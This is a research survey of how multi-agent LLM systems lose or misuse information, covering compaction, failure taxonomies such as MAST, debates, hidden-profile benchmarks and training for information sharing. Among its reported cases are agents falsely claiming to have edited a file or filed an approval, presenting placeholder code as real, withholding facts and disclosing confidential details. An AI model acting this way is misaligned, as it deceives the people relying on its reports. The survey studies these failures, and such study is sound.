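The tasks also differed in length limits. Zeng's models had to preserve everything and could write as much as they needed. The workers who shortened medical abstracts had to discard half the text at every step, and they often lost the conclusion, even though they too received it already worked out. A capable model seems fairly likely to preserve facts that someone has already worked out, as long as the message has room for them.

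Updating a book summary incrementally has the same structure as Liu's relay. The running summary corresponds to the note, each new chunk to a new life, and a clue that matters only many chapters later to the lamp.

It is unclear how large this effect would be in real work. The games are small and artificial, and Liu has not released the code, which makes the results harder to check. People may also do better than these models. Liu cites an experiment in which chains of human players learned new video games about as fast as individuals who played alone for longer. However, those players had two lives each and could pass on a route through the game, which would have been useless in Liu's games.

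### Compaction as a running summary

Compaction, which replaces an agent's working history with a summary, often repeats the same pattern within a single task. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write the update as

S_t = C(S_{t−1}, Δ_t)

where S_{t−1} is the previous summary, Δ_t is everything that has happened since, and C is the model that writes the new summary. As in incremental updating, early details survive only through the summary, unless the agent realizes that it needs them and can look them up in files or databases.

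Even one compaction can give unpredictable results. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, had four models summarize the same history ten times with the same prompt. For gpt-oss-120B, the standard deviation of the summary's length rose from 20 per cent of the average with a history of 4,000 tokens to 69 per cent with 96,000. The summaries also became less alike in meaning, with their average similarity falling from 0.83 to 0.62 on a scale where 1 means identical. The other three models showed comparable declines in similarity.

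Longer histories also lost a larger share of their text. Across the four models, Cim and colleagues found that a history of 2,000 tokens produced a summary of about 1,000 tokens, while a history 48 times as long produced a summary of only about 3,000. These tests covered single compactions, and the similarity score doesn't show which facts were missing. But if the lost details vary by chance, two runs of the same agent could retain different information.

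Min and colleagues tested repeated compaction in AppWorld, where agents do tasks in simulated apps and can look up most information again. With its full history, the model MiniMax-M3 succeeded in 85.7 per cent of attempts at 168 tasks. The rate fell to 71.4 per cent with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and the standard summary prompt from OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The model also became less consistent, with the share of tasks it solved in only one of two attempts rising from about 17 to 24 per cent.

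To measure how compaction changes behaviour, the researchers stopped the agent at many points and sampled its next action 24 times from each of several versions of its history. They compared each version's mix of actions with the mix from the full history, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.149 when the agent had the previous summary and the recent steps in full, 0.233 when a new summary included the recent steps, and 0.289 when the recent steps were left out. Summarizing the recent steps therefore increased the difference about 60% as much as leaving them out did.

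In a further test, the agent continued from the same state in AppWorld with either the recent steps in full or the new summary. With the summary, the apps rejected its next action more often, by about 11 percentage points, and it repeated more calls it had already made over the following actions. It was also slower to stop when a task was finished. At the tightest limit, it ended the task in 44.6 per cent of samples taken at the final step, compared with 66.6 per cent with the full history.

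Deleting the oldest text sometimes worked as well as summarizing it. On a separate set of 147 tasks, deletion matched or slightly beat summaries at limits of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and did much worse only at the tightest limit (42.2 per cent against 72.8). But on the 168 test tasks, it was already worse at about 4,000 tokens, scoring 63.7 per cent. Deletion keeps the latest steps word for word, which may matter most in AppWorld because the agent can look up older information again.

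The damage was greater on longer tasks, which may be because it builds up with each compaction. But longer tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong for other reasons, and Min and colleagues did not test a version that wrote each summary from the complete history. Their results show that this kind of compaction harms an agent's work, but not how much of the harm comes from repeated compaction.

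## Classifications of multi-agent failure

Zeng could count lost facts because software had generated the briefs and kept a list of what each one contained. No such list exists when a team of agents fixes a bug or drafts a legal memo, so researchers read the trace, the full log of messages and actions from one run, and label what went wrong. Four taxonomies made this way together cover about 8,000 runs. The frequency of each kind of failure in them depends on what the researchers counted, who or what labelled the failures, and which models were running.

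### From logs to labels

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). To build it, six experts first read 150 traces from five systems, with no categories fixed in advance. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on this work. They described every problem they saw, compared descriptions across systems, and grouped similar ones until they found nothing new in further traces. Social scientists call this method grounded theory.

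The next step was to test whether people could apply the labels consistently. Three experts separately labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions, then did the same with two more sets of five. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts averaged 0.88 in the final rounds. By then they had spent about ten hours settling disagreements, so newcomers might well agree less. On traces from two systems that had played no part in developing the labels, human agreement was 0.79.

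OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. In a test against the experts, 94 per cent of its decisions matched theirs. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because most failures are absent from most traces and an annotator who nearly always answers "absent" will usually be right. Working back from the reported figures, chance agreement is about 74 per cent, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.77. The model missed 23 per cent of the labels the experts had given, and 17 per cent of the labels it gave were wrong. Without examples in its prompt, it missed 38 per cent and kappa fell to 0.58.

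### MAST's fourteen modes

The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks. The frameworks include ChatDev and MetaGPT, which simulate software companies, and HyperAgent, in which a planner directs specialist agents to fix bugs. The tasks are programming, mathematics and general assistance.

MAST sorts 14 failure modes into three categories. In the paper's latest version, system design issues account for 44.2 per cent, inter-agent misalignment for 32.4 per cent and task verification for 23.5 per cent. An earlier version, based on just over 200 traces, had 41.8, 36.9 and 21.3 per cent, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These are the modes that concern information:

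| Mode | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of conversation history | An agent disregards recent exchanges and goes back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason and may lose its progress | 2.2% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete data without requesting more | 6.8% |
| Information withholding | An agent keeps back something that could change another agent's decision | 0.85% |
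| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it | 1.9% |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's action doesn't follow from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | Nobody properly checks the result | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | A check takes place but fails to validate something crucial | 9.1% |

The other modes are repeating steps (15.7 per cent), not recognizing when to stop (12.4), violating the task's requirements (11.8), drifting off the task (7.4), stopping too early (6.2) and stepping outside a role (1.5).

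In one case of loss of history, an agent found that a software library was missing and switched to another, but later went back to the missing one. In a case of failure to ask for clarification, a Spotify agent asked its supervisor for an access token. The supervisor searched the stored passwords, and a password was used as the token. In a case of ignored input, an agent had to work out how long a painter needs for seven remaining rooms at seven hours each. It read another agent's answer of 49 hours and confirmed that 84 − 35 is 49, but still gave its own earlier answer of 14.

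The percentages must be shares of all the labels, although Cemri and colleagues' caption describes them as the prevalence of each mode in 1,642 traces. They add up to 100 even though a single trace can have more than one label. Also, 327 of the 400 traces that used open models have the label for repeated steps. Those 327 traces alone are 19.9 per cent of the whole collection, more than the 15.7 per cent given for the mode. Withholding accounts for less than 1 per cent of the labels, but it may have happened in more than 1 per cent of the runs.

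Shares of labels also give more weight to models that fail in many ways at once. CodeLlama, with 7 billion parameters, produced 12 per cent of the traces and averaged 6.9 labels per trace, compared with 2.5 for Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 32 billion parameters.

### Four faults at the handoff

In *AgentAsk*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) labelled individual messages between two agents. They audited 824 execution logs and sorted the errors into four types. They also built a small model, also called AgentAsk, that reads each handoff and can ask one of the agents a short question before the work continues. On benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and coding, they counted the four types again and recorded how often one question was enough.

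| Fault | What goes wrong | Share in the logs | Share on the benchmarks | One question was enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | The message lacks a condition, unit or special case | 29.1% | 36.8% | 82.5% |
| Signal corruption | A wrong fact or malformed result passes on as true | 36.8% | 30.9% | 75.4% |
| Referential drift | Agents use a name, pronoun or variable for different things | 27.3% | 20.7% | 58.3% |
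| Capability gap | The task goes to an agent with the wrong skills | 6.8% | 11.6% | 49.5% |

The last column shows how often AgentAsk determined that no further question was needed at the same handoff, not how often the final answer was right.

Signal corruption is the most common fault in the logs, while data gap is the most common on the benchmarks, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere. Lin and colleagues write that the four types account for most failures, but the percentages don't show this. Both sets add up to 100 per cent because they count only errors that fit one of the four types.

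Several annotators labelled the logs, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.84. They also compared their labels and resolved disagreements over several rounds. If the kappa was calculated from the labels after those rounds, it overstates how well the annotators would agree working alone.

Data gaps make up 29.1 per cent of handoff faults, while withholding makes up 0.85 per cent of all failures in a run, including repeated steps and failing to stop. The two figures are compatible because they are shares of different totals. Withholding is also defined more narrowly, since it requires that an agent had the information and kept it back, while a data gap requires only that the information was missing from the message.

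### One bug report under two taxonomies

One trace that Cemri and colleagues print shows how much a failure's label can depend on the taxonomy. HyperAgent had to fix a bug in pylint, a program that checks Python code. When a user typed an unrecognized option, pylint printed a long technical error report as well as a readable message. The Navigator agent found the lines that raised the error, worked out that nothing caught it, and wrote a fix that would print a short message instead.

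The Navigator's message to the Planner contained none of this. It named the right file and function but quoted only part of the function, replacing the lines that raised the error with dots. It also gave a "key code snippet" from a second file, right after saying that the method was only likely to be there. The snippet's body was an empty placeholder. The Planner thanked the Navigator and proposed to investigate how to change the error handling, which the Navigator had already done.

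The MAST annotators labelled this a reasoning–action mismatch because the Navigator had found the solution but told the Planner something else. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, the missing diagnosis would be a data gap, and the placeholder presented as real code would probably be signal corruption. In the terms used for summaries, the first is an omission and the second appears to be a fabrication. The MAST label records the difference between what the Navigator worked out and what it wrote, but doesn't show that the message contained invented code.

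MAST's own labels also vary between similar cases. In two other HyperAgent traces, both about bugs in the plotting library matplotlib, the Navigator again generated a solution but didn't pass it on. Annotators labelled one as information withholding and stepping outside a role, since nobody had asked the Navigator for solutions. They labelled the other as repeated steps, conversation reset and stepping outside a role. Only one of the three cases in which the Navigator didn't pass on a solution therefore counts towards the 0.85 per cent for withholding. Some of the 13.2 per cent for reasoning–action mismatch may well be cases of withholding.

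Cemri and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They point out that missing information can result from withholding, ignored input or lost context, and argue that fine-grained modes help to separate these causes. They also checked how often labels occur together, and found that correlations were low between the three categories (0.17 to 0.32) but reached 0.63 between individual modes. They warn that a model annotator may confuse modes with similar symptoms.

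Low correlations can't rule out the inconsistency in the HyperAgent traces, though. If annotators sometimes choose one label and sometimes another for the same behaviour, the two labels will seldom appear together, so their correlation will be low.

Later papers have applied the labels even more loosely. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats mode 2.4, information withholding, as agents interpreting the same target differently. It applies the mode, as the closest match, to a group of forecasting agents that settled on a midpoint, but acknowledges that the match is imperfect.

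### Failed debates

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over multiple rounds. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks this way, on subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and coding. The final answer was wrong in 3,543 tasks. They excluded those that ended after one round, which left 3,211 failed debates.

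Language models built most of this taxonomy. The researchers set six broad categories in advance: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. GPT-5.4-nano summarized each failed debate and proposed short tags for what had gone wrong. Software merged near-duplicates and grouped the tags that didn't fit the taxonomy, and another model decided whether to give each group a new label. The finished taxonomy has 24 labels under the six categories, some of them divided further.

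Three people then annotated each of 200 failed debates. They first described the errors in their own words, without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4 per cent of what they described matched one of its narrower labels. When they used the taxonomy, any two annotators' labels overlapped on average by 73 per cent for the narrower labels and 82 per cent for the broad categories. Measured against the annotators' agreed labels, the automatic labels had F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.91 respectively. Unlike kappa, neither overlap nor F1 corrects for chance agreement, so an annotator who always chooses a category that applies to nearly every debate will nearly always agree with the others about it.

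A recovery failure occurs when agents have a correction, a better answer or new evidence but don't end up using it. Recovery failures appear in 94.9 per cent of the failed debates, and consensus failures, typically agreeing too early, appear in 83.4 per cent. The figure for recovery failures is high partly because every debate in the sample ended with a wrong answer, so any mistake that mattered had gone uncorrected.

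Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended with the right answer, using a prompt that did not reveal the outcome. Of these, 91.2 per cent contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates (35 per cent of each), and so were errors with tools and evidence (39 and 38 per cent). Recovery failures appeared in 37 per cent of the successful debates and 94 per cent of the failed ones, and consensus failures in 51 and 93 per cent. (This comparison leaves out coding and adjusts for the mix of subjects, which may be why the last figure differs from 83.4.)

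The label doesn't simply mean a wrong answer, since recovery failures also occur in debates that end well. The size of the difference between failed and successful debates is less certain, because the model that summarized the failed debates may have been more inclined to see missed corrections when describing failures. But that bias would probably have raised the counts for reasoning errors too, and those are the same in both groups.

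A simpler count, which uses no labels, supports the same conclusion. Across six of the datasets, the majority started out wrong in 61 per cent of debates, and two-thirds of those majorities were still wrong at the end. On medical questions, however, about 60 per cent of wrong majorities were corrected. Majorities that started out right stayed right about 90 per cent of the time.

### Agents that work for different people

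In MAST and in the debates, all the agents are on the same side. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studies agents that represent different people or organizations, called principals. A buyer's agent might negotiate with a seller's agent, or a law firm's lead agent might need documents that only a colleague's agent holds. Each agent ran in its own environment with private files, instructions and tools, and could reach the others only by sending messages.

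They recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, from legal work and customer records to market trading. Software tagged events such as which agents contacted which, researchers grouped the behaviour into types, and they checked the tags that mattered most against the logs. The logs are what make this possible, since a false statement that a file is missing looks the same in a message as a true one. The taxonomy has 20 modes in four categories:

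- **Discovery and delegation:** an agent fails to find out what another can do, or hands over work badly. Some lead agents had a directory of colleagues and contacted none of them. Whether they did so depended mostly on whether the task named the documents those colleagues held.
- **Grounding and consistency:** an agent acts on a wrong picture of what others hold, or the parties' records disagree. One agent's antitrust memo lists an expert report as "not provided". Another agent had it, and the author never asked.
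- **Verification:** an agent relies on a claim without checking it, or notices a contradiction and does nothing about it.
- **Conduct and fidelity:** an agent acts against its principal's legitimate interests or breaks the rules. One reported "Approved and filed" when no record of the approval existed where it should have been.

Shekkizhar and colleagues saw no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source, though agents sometimes redid calculations. In one dispute over a delivery, the seller's agent told the platform's agent that the destination matched the order, but the seller's own filed record had a different postal code. The platform's agent accepted the claim and held the money when it should have refunded the buyer.

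A claim that "no run" showed something is hard to establish in a collection of this size because it requires the tagging to have missed nothing, and Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed some failures. They offer the taxonomy as an account of which failures occur and make no claim about rates. Each family of models ran in software designed for it (Anthropic's models always used Claude Code, for example), so the researchers could not separate the effect of the model from that of the software.

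Omission is also harder to classify when agents represent different principals. A negotiator can properly keep a reserve price private, but an agent should not hide evidence of a security breach, and the two cases may look much the same from the messages alone. An agent can also disclose too much. In one contract dispute, both sides filed matching records of a $24,000 settlement, and the outcome passed all ten checks, but the vendor's agent scored only 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential details of what caused the incident.

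### Labels that fit no kind of content loss

Omission, distortion and fabrication describe the content of a message. The labels in the four taxonomies often describe what agents did with a message, or failed to do. Sorted by their definitions, the main ones fall out roughly like this:

| Taxonomy | Omission | Distortion | Fabrication | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | Lost history; conversation reset; withholding | No mode | No mode | Ignored input; no clarification sought; reasoning–action mismatch; weak verification; the other six modes |
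| Lin and colleagues | Data gap | Referential drift; signal corruption | Signal corruption, if nothing supports the wrong fact | Capability gap |
| Pitre and colleagues | No clear match | Misread question | Unsupported assumption | Premature consensus; ignored correction; ignored tool result |
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | Dropped limit on a delegated task; findings never passed on | Changed limit on a delegated task; conflicting records | Claimed action that never happened; document wrongly declared missing | No contact with colleagues; no re-checking; disclosure; collusion |

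Some of these placements are debatable. For example, when one debater gives a correct answer and the group then drops it, the failure could count as an omission because the final answer leaves it out. But every agent had read the correct answer, and a longer or more faithful message would not have helped.

The last column contains a large share of the labels, many of which describe information that arrived intact but that no agent used or checked. These runs would get a perfect score on a test of fact recall in the messages. Experiments that give each agent facts the others lack can distinguish information that agents never sent from information that they received and ignored.

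MAST has no mode for distortion or fabrication because Cemri and colleagues chose to concentrate on patterns that better system design could improve, though they acknowledge that some failures, such as hallucination, come from the models themselves. Invented content ends up under other modes. When an editing agent in HyperAgent falsely claimed to have changed a file, the annotators classified the failure as stopping too early. *LumiMAS* (2025), a system for monitoring agents, links hallucination to three MAST modes: conversation reset, drifting off the task and reasoning–action mismatch. MAST's percentages therefore can't show how often agents make things up.

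One common failure is output in the wrong format, which leaves the system without an answer. *MASLab* (2025) examined the errors of the AgentVerse framework running on Qwen-2.5-14B. Formatting failures accounted for 57 per cent of the errors on a mathematics test and 53 per cent on a test of general knowledge. Newer models probably make this mistake less often.

### From frequency to cause

A label records that something happened in a run, but it doesn't show that the run would have succeeded without it. Finding the step that decided the outcome is harder. Pitre and colleagues recommend using their labels as evidence for debugging, not as causal explanations. For example, they found that agents went on to ignore a tool's result in 11.6 per cent of the debates in which they had agreed too early, 2.8 times the rate at the same stage of debates without early agreement. Early agreement may have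 led the agents to ignore the result, or a confusing question may have caused both.

Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and concluded that two failure modes, withholding information and not recognizing when to stop, occur almost only in failed runs and are probably critical. The conclusion about withholding seems to rest on two runs. The label appears in 5 per cent of ChatDev's failed runs and 5.6 per cent of MetaGPT's, which fit one run in 20 and one in 18, and in none of the successful runs. In MetaGPT, violating the task's requirements was twice as common in successful runs as in failed ones, which is hard to explain except by the small number of runs.

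Errors by the model annotator matter most for rare modes. The test results for o1 imply that when a mode was absent, o1 still reported it about 3 per cent of the time. If a mode is present in 1 per cent of traces and o1 detects it at its average rate of 77 per cent, o1 would flag about 3.6 per cent of traces, and nearly four out of five of those flags would be wrong. The error rate surely varies from mode to mode, but the human-labelled set released with the paper has only 21 traces, too few to measure it for a mode as uncommon as withholding.

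A breakdown of failures by type can mislead even when every label is right. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents search for evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Consensus errors made up a larger share of the failures that remained. If that share had risen from a hypothetical 80 per cent to 90 per cent, consensus errors would still have fallen from about 60 to 33 per cent of all debates. Someone who saw only the breakdown of failures might conclude that the search tool had made agents agree too easily.

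The search result is better evidence about causes than any of the frequencies, because the researchers changed one thing and kept the test questions the same. Lin and colleagues similarly added AgentAsk's clarifying questions to four existing frameworks and changed nothing else. Average accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. This suggests that some failures in those systems started at a handoff, though the gain could also come from giving the agents another chance to work on the problem.

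The comparable test for MAST ran ChatDev on 32 programming tasks. Clearer role descriptions raised the number of successes from 8 (25 per cent) to 11 (34.4 per cent). A redesign, in which work continued until one agent confirmed that every review comment had been addressed, raised it to 13 (40.6 per cent). On a larger standard coding test, the same changes added only 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points.

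Cemri and colleagues use these results to answer the objection that better models will make the failures disappear. They argue that an organization of capable people can still fail if its structure is bad, and that the same model did better in a better-designed system. This is good evidence that design matters, but it doesn't show how many of the failures a stronger model would avoid. Their comparison of models in MetaGPT suggests that the choice of model matters too, since GPT-4o had 39 per cent fewer system design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

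All the models in MAST date from early 2025 or before, and GPT-4o alone produced 44 per cent of the traces. Lin and colleagues ran their benchmark tests on GPT-4o-mini, and the debates used open models, some as small as 3 billion parameters. Only Shekkizhar and colleagues used models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their agents still failed to ask for documents they needed and accepted other agents' claims without checking them, so newer models have not eliminated these failures. But the tasks are different and the paper gives no overall rates, so it can't show whether the failures have become rarer. Rerunning MAST's tasks with current models and the same annotator would be a first test of that.

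## Information not sent or not used

A team of agents can make a decision without using a fact that one of them had, either because that agent never passed it on or because another agent received it and did not act on it. For example, a purchasing agent might pay an invoice twice because nobody told it about the first payment, or because it read the message and paid anyway. A fuller message would prevent the mistake only in the first case.

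MAST has separate labels for information that an agent doesn't send (withholding) and information that an agent receives but doesn't use (ignored input). Chu and Shen treat these as failures of selection and utilization, respectively. Experimenters can tell the two apart by choosing which facts to give each agent.

### An evacuation with four private facts

Social psychologists use hidden-profile tasks, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985, to test whether groups pool what their members know. Everyone in a group gets the same facts, which favour a wrong option, and each member also gets private facts. The group can identify the right option only by pooling the private facts, and nobody knows in advance which of their facts are private.

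Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give such tasks to language models. In one of them, four agents choose between evacuating to West City, East Town or North Hill. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies ready, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has a school that lacks privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it, though it also has a driveway. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each agent also has one private fact:

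| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The river and the dam together mean the bridge will probably flood, and the truck and the fire suggest the tunnel is blocked. That leaves North Hill, by the driveway.

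Each of these facts is of little use alone, like the connector types in Chu and Shen's example. A truck heading to the tunnel even sounds like good news for East Town. So an agent has little reason to mention its private fact before the seven that everyone has.

### Thirty per cent against eighty

The resulting benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. Li and his co-authors wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and selected 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly at least 80 per cent of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20 per cent of the time when given only one agent's facts and no discussion.

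Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. The best groups used Gemini 2.5 Pro and reached 67.1 per cent, 31 points below what that model achieved with all the facts. Groups of GPT-5-Nano agents did no better after discussion than before.

People find these tasks hard too. On the three hand-written tasks, human accuracy rose from 12.5 per cent before discussion to 38.5 per cent after it, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent when it had all the facts. GPT-4.1 was therefore better than people at drawing the conclusion from complete information, but worse at bringing the information together.

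### Longer discussions, other prompts and larger groups

Li and colleagues tested whether the number of discussion rounds affected the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups on the same three tasks. Accuracy was 10.8 per cent after five rounds, 20.0 after ten, 23.3 after 15 and 13.3 after 20. They suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the figures for 15 and 20 rounds have margins of error of about 7 and 3 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

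Prompts that asked for cooperation or step-by-step reasoning left accuracy between 20 and 24 per cent. Telling agents that others might have different information raised it to 36.7 per cent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 per cent. Instructing one agent in four to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent.

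Larger groups mostly did worse. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 51.4 per cent with three agents, 32.1 per cent with four and 2.3 per cent with seven. Some decline is expected when every private fact has to come up. If each fact had an 80 per cent chance of coming up, all of them would do so in 51 per cent of groups of three but only 21 per cent of groups of seven. The size of the decline is uncertain because each group size had its own tasks, with only five for each size above four, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

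### Making every agent disclose its facts

To find out whether the agents were failing to send facts or failing to use them, the researchers had software add everything an agent knew to its first message. They compared this with other arrangements on 18 tasks:

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A secretary agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
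| Two rounds of exchange, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Software discloses all facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models nearly always chose correctly when all the facts were in the conversation, so the main obstacle in these tasks was agents' failure to share facts. The secretary could summarize only what agents had already shared, so its large effect on Gemini suggests that Gemini's groups often had useful facts in the conversation but had not combined them.

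In the exchange arrangement, each agent states one or two relevant facts per round and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then sums up the evidence and votes. The prompt doesn't reveal that the agents have different information, but it suits the benchmark because the shared facts always favour a wrong option, so a reason against the leading option is likely to be a private fact. The instruction might help less, or even do harm, when the shared facts favour the correct option.

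The gains might also be smaller on other tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55.0 per cent on the full benchmark, compared with 17.3 per cent here, so these tasks may have been unusually hard or scored more strictly.

### The cost of splitting a puzzle

Agents in HiddenBench don't know that their information differs. In Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, the gaps are easier to see. In one maze puzzle, for example, two agents each get a map with about half the cells replaced by question marks. There are 32 kinds of puzzle, nearly all easy enough for one agent to solve alone. The collaboration tax is

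tax = s_solo − s_pair

where s_solo is a model's average score with the whole puzzle and s_pair is the average score of two copies that each have part of it. Scores run from 0 to 1.

Across 11 models, working in pairs lowered scores by an average of 28 per cent compared with working alone. The drop was 44 per cent for spatial puzzles such as mazes, 24 per cent for questions about networks such as family trees, and 15 per cent for constraint puzzles such as scheduling. The weakest models lost about half their solo score, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles.

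Combining two partial views could itself be hard, so Sun and colleagues also gave both views to a single agent. On spatial puzzles, this agent scored 0.699, compared with 0.748 for an agent with the whole puzzle and 0.426 for a pair of agents with one view each. Having to combine the views therefore lowered the score by 0.049, and dividing them between two agents lowered it by another 0.273, or 85 per cent of the total drop. The share was 86 per cent for networks and 80 per cent for constraints. Lack of space can't explain much of the drop from dividing the views, since an agent could have sent its whole half of a seven-by-seven maze in one short message.

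### Four things that successful pairs do

A model wrote descriptions of 700 failed runs, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 16 themes. They derived four stages of a successful conversation from these themes, and another model then checked each run for those stages.

| Stage | What it requires | A run without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Every claim comes from what the agents were given | A Claude agent swapped rows and columns when listing walls, and the false walls shaped the route |
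| Querying | One agent asks the other for a specific fact | Two GPT-4o-mini agents announced clues in turn, never asked for any, and got 1 of 12 answers right |
| Integration | An agent writes out the combined facts before proposing an answer | Two DeepSeek agents agreed on the first move in a maze and stopped |
| Re-derivation | The receiver works through the answer before accepting it | A DeepSeek agent proposed a route through a wall on its own map and ended the conversation in the same message |

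An agent may not send a fact if no other agent asks for it. Facts that do arrive may go unused if the receiving agent does not integrate or re-derive them. Grounding concerns distorted or fabricated claims, which are a separate problem.

About two-thirds of failed runs lacked at least two of the four stages. Querying alone was missing in 13.9 per cent of them, and integration was never the only missing stage. In 12.8 per cent of failed runs, the checker found all four stages, so missing stages don't account for every failure.

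The researchers then added a rule for each stage to the prompt. Agents had to cite the source of every figure, ask a specific question in their second message, list the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the answer before finishing. All four rules together recovered 38 per cent of the tax, give or take 14 points. Recovery fell to 10 per cent without the recomputing rule and 18 per cent without the question rule, but removing the rule about combined facts made almost no difference, at 36 per cent. The margins of error overlap, so this ranking of the rules is tentative. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the paper reports an average gain of 0.079 points in one place and a rise from 0.402 to 0.439, about half as much, in another.

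### Training models to send useful facts

Prompts have to be written for each system, so Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, tried to train the behaviour instead. In their training game, a team picks the best of four options from a table that rates each option on five attributes. Each agent sees only some of the ratings. Software can therefore calculate the probability P_i that agent i should give to the correct option, based on the ratings it has seen or received. The team's surprisal is

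Φ = −Σ_i log₂ P_i

and a message is worth the amount by which it lowers Φ. Suppose one agent tells two others a rating that raises P_i from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of them. Each listener's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits. Repeating the rating is worth nothing. A request earns credit for what a truthful answer would be worth, and an invented rating brings a penalty even if it happens to point to the right option. A separate reward covers use, and depends on whether an agent chooses sensibly and adds up the ratings it has correctly.

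The training improved average scores for all three small models on seven other collaboration tasks. On HiddenBench, Qwen3-8B rose from 64.2 to 75.0 per cent, Qwen3-4B from 64.6 to 71.9 and Gemma-3-4B from 33.9 to 40.0. Rewarding only the team's final answer raised Qwen3-8B to 67.3 per cent, though for Gemma-3-4B it worked slightly better than the new rewards.

Even before training, Qwen3-8B scored more than twice the average of the 15 models in the original HiddenBench tests, but the scores aren't comparable because the procedures differed. For example, Chen and her co-authors let each agent reason at length in private before voting, and took the majority's choice. The private reasoning may have helped agents use the information they had received.

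In one HiddenBench task, a team has to choose a warehouse for relief supplies after a storm. Before training, two of the four Qwen3-8B agents never disclosed their private facts. One had learned that Central Depot's generator was beyond quick repair, but mentioned only the general risk of "a warehouse with a damaged generator". All four voted for Bayview Warehouse, including the agent whose private fact was that Bayview had lost half its roof and couldn't keep supplies dry. The team therefore failed both to send information and to use it. After training, the agents shared both missing facts in the first round, and all four chose the right warehouse.

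### Why the withholding rate barely moved

Chen and colleagues measured the change by counting the private facts the agents disclosed on HiddenBench and by having GPT-5-mini label whole conversations with MAST's failure modes.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Private facts disclosed, Qwen3-8B | 68.5% | 74.3% |
| Private facts disclosed, Qwen3-4B | 24.5% | 33.9% |
| Private facts disclosed, Gemma-3-4B | 9.9% | 15.3% |
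| Conversations with withholding | 18.5% | 18.7% |
| Conversations with ignored input | 26.3% | 22.8% |

Disclosure rose for every model, yet the judged rate of withholding barely changed. Chen and her co-authors say only that the two measures capture different aspects of sharing, but how each one works suggests several reasons for the difference.

Counting the facts a team discloses shows partial progress that a label for the whole conversation may miss. If a team discloses two of its four private facts before training and three afterwards, the share disclosed rises from 50 to 75 per cent. A judge could still correctly label both conversations as withholding, because each leaves out an important fact.

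The judge also seems to miss much of what agents leave out. It found withholding in fewer than a fifth of conversations, although Gemma's agents left about nine in ten private facts unsaid on HiddenBench. A judge that sees only the messages can't detect a fact that nobody mentions. One that also sees the private facts must still determine whether a missing fact could have changed another agent's decision, as MAST's definition requires. The label rates also combine three benchmarks, including MathChat, where a model works on math problems with a program that runs its tools, so there are no teammates with private facts.

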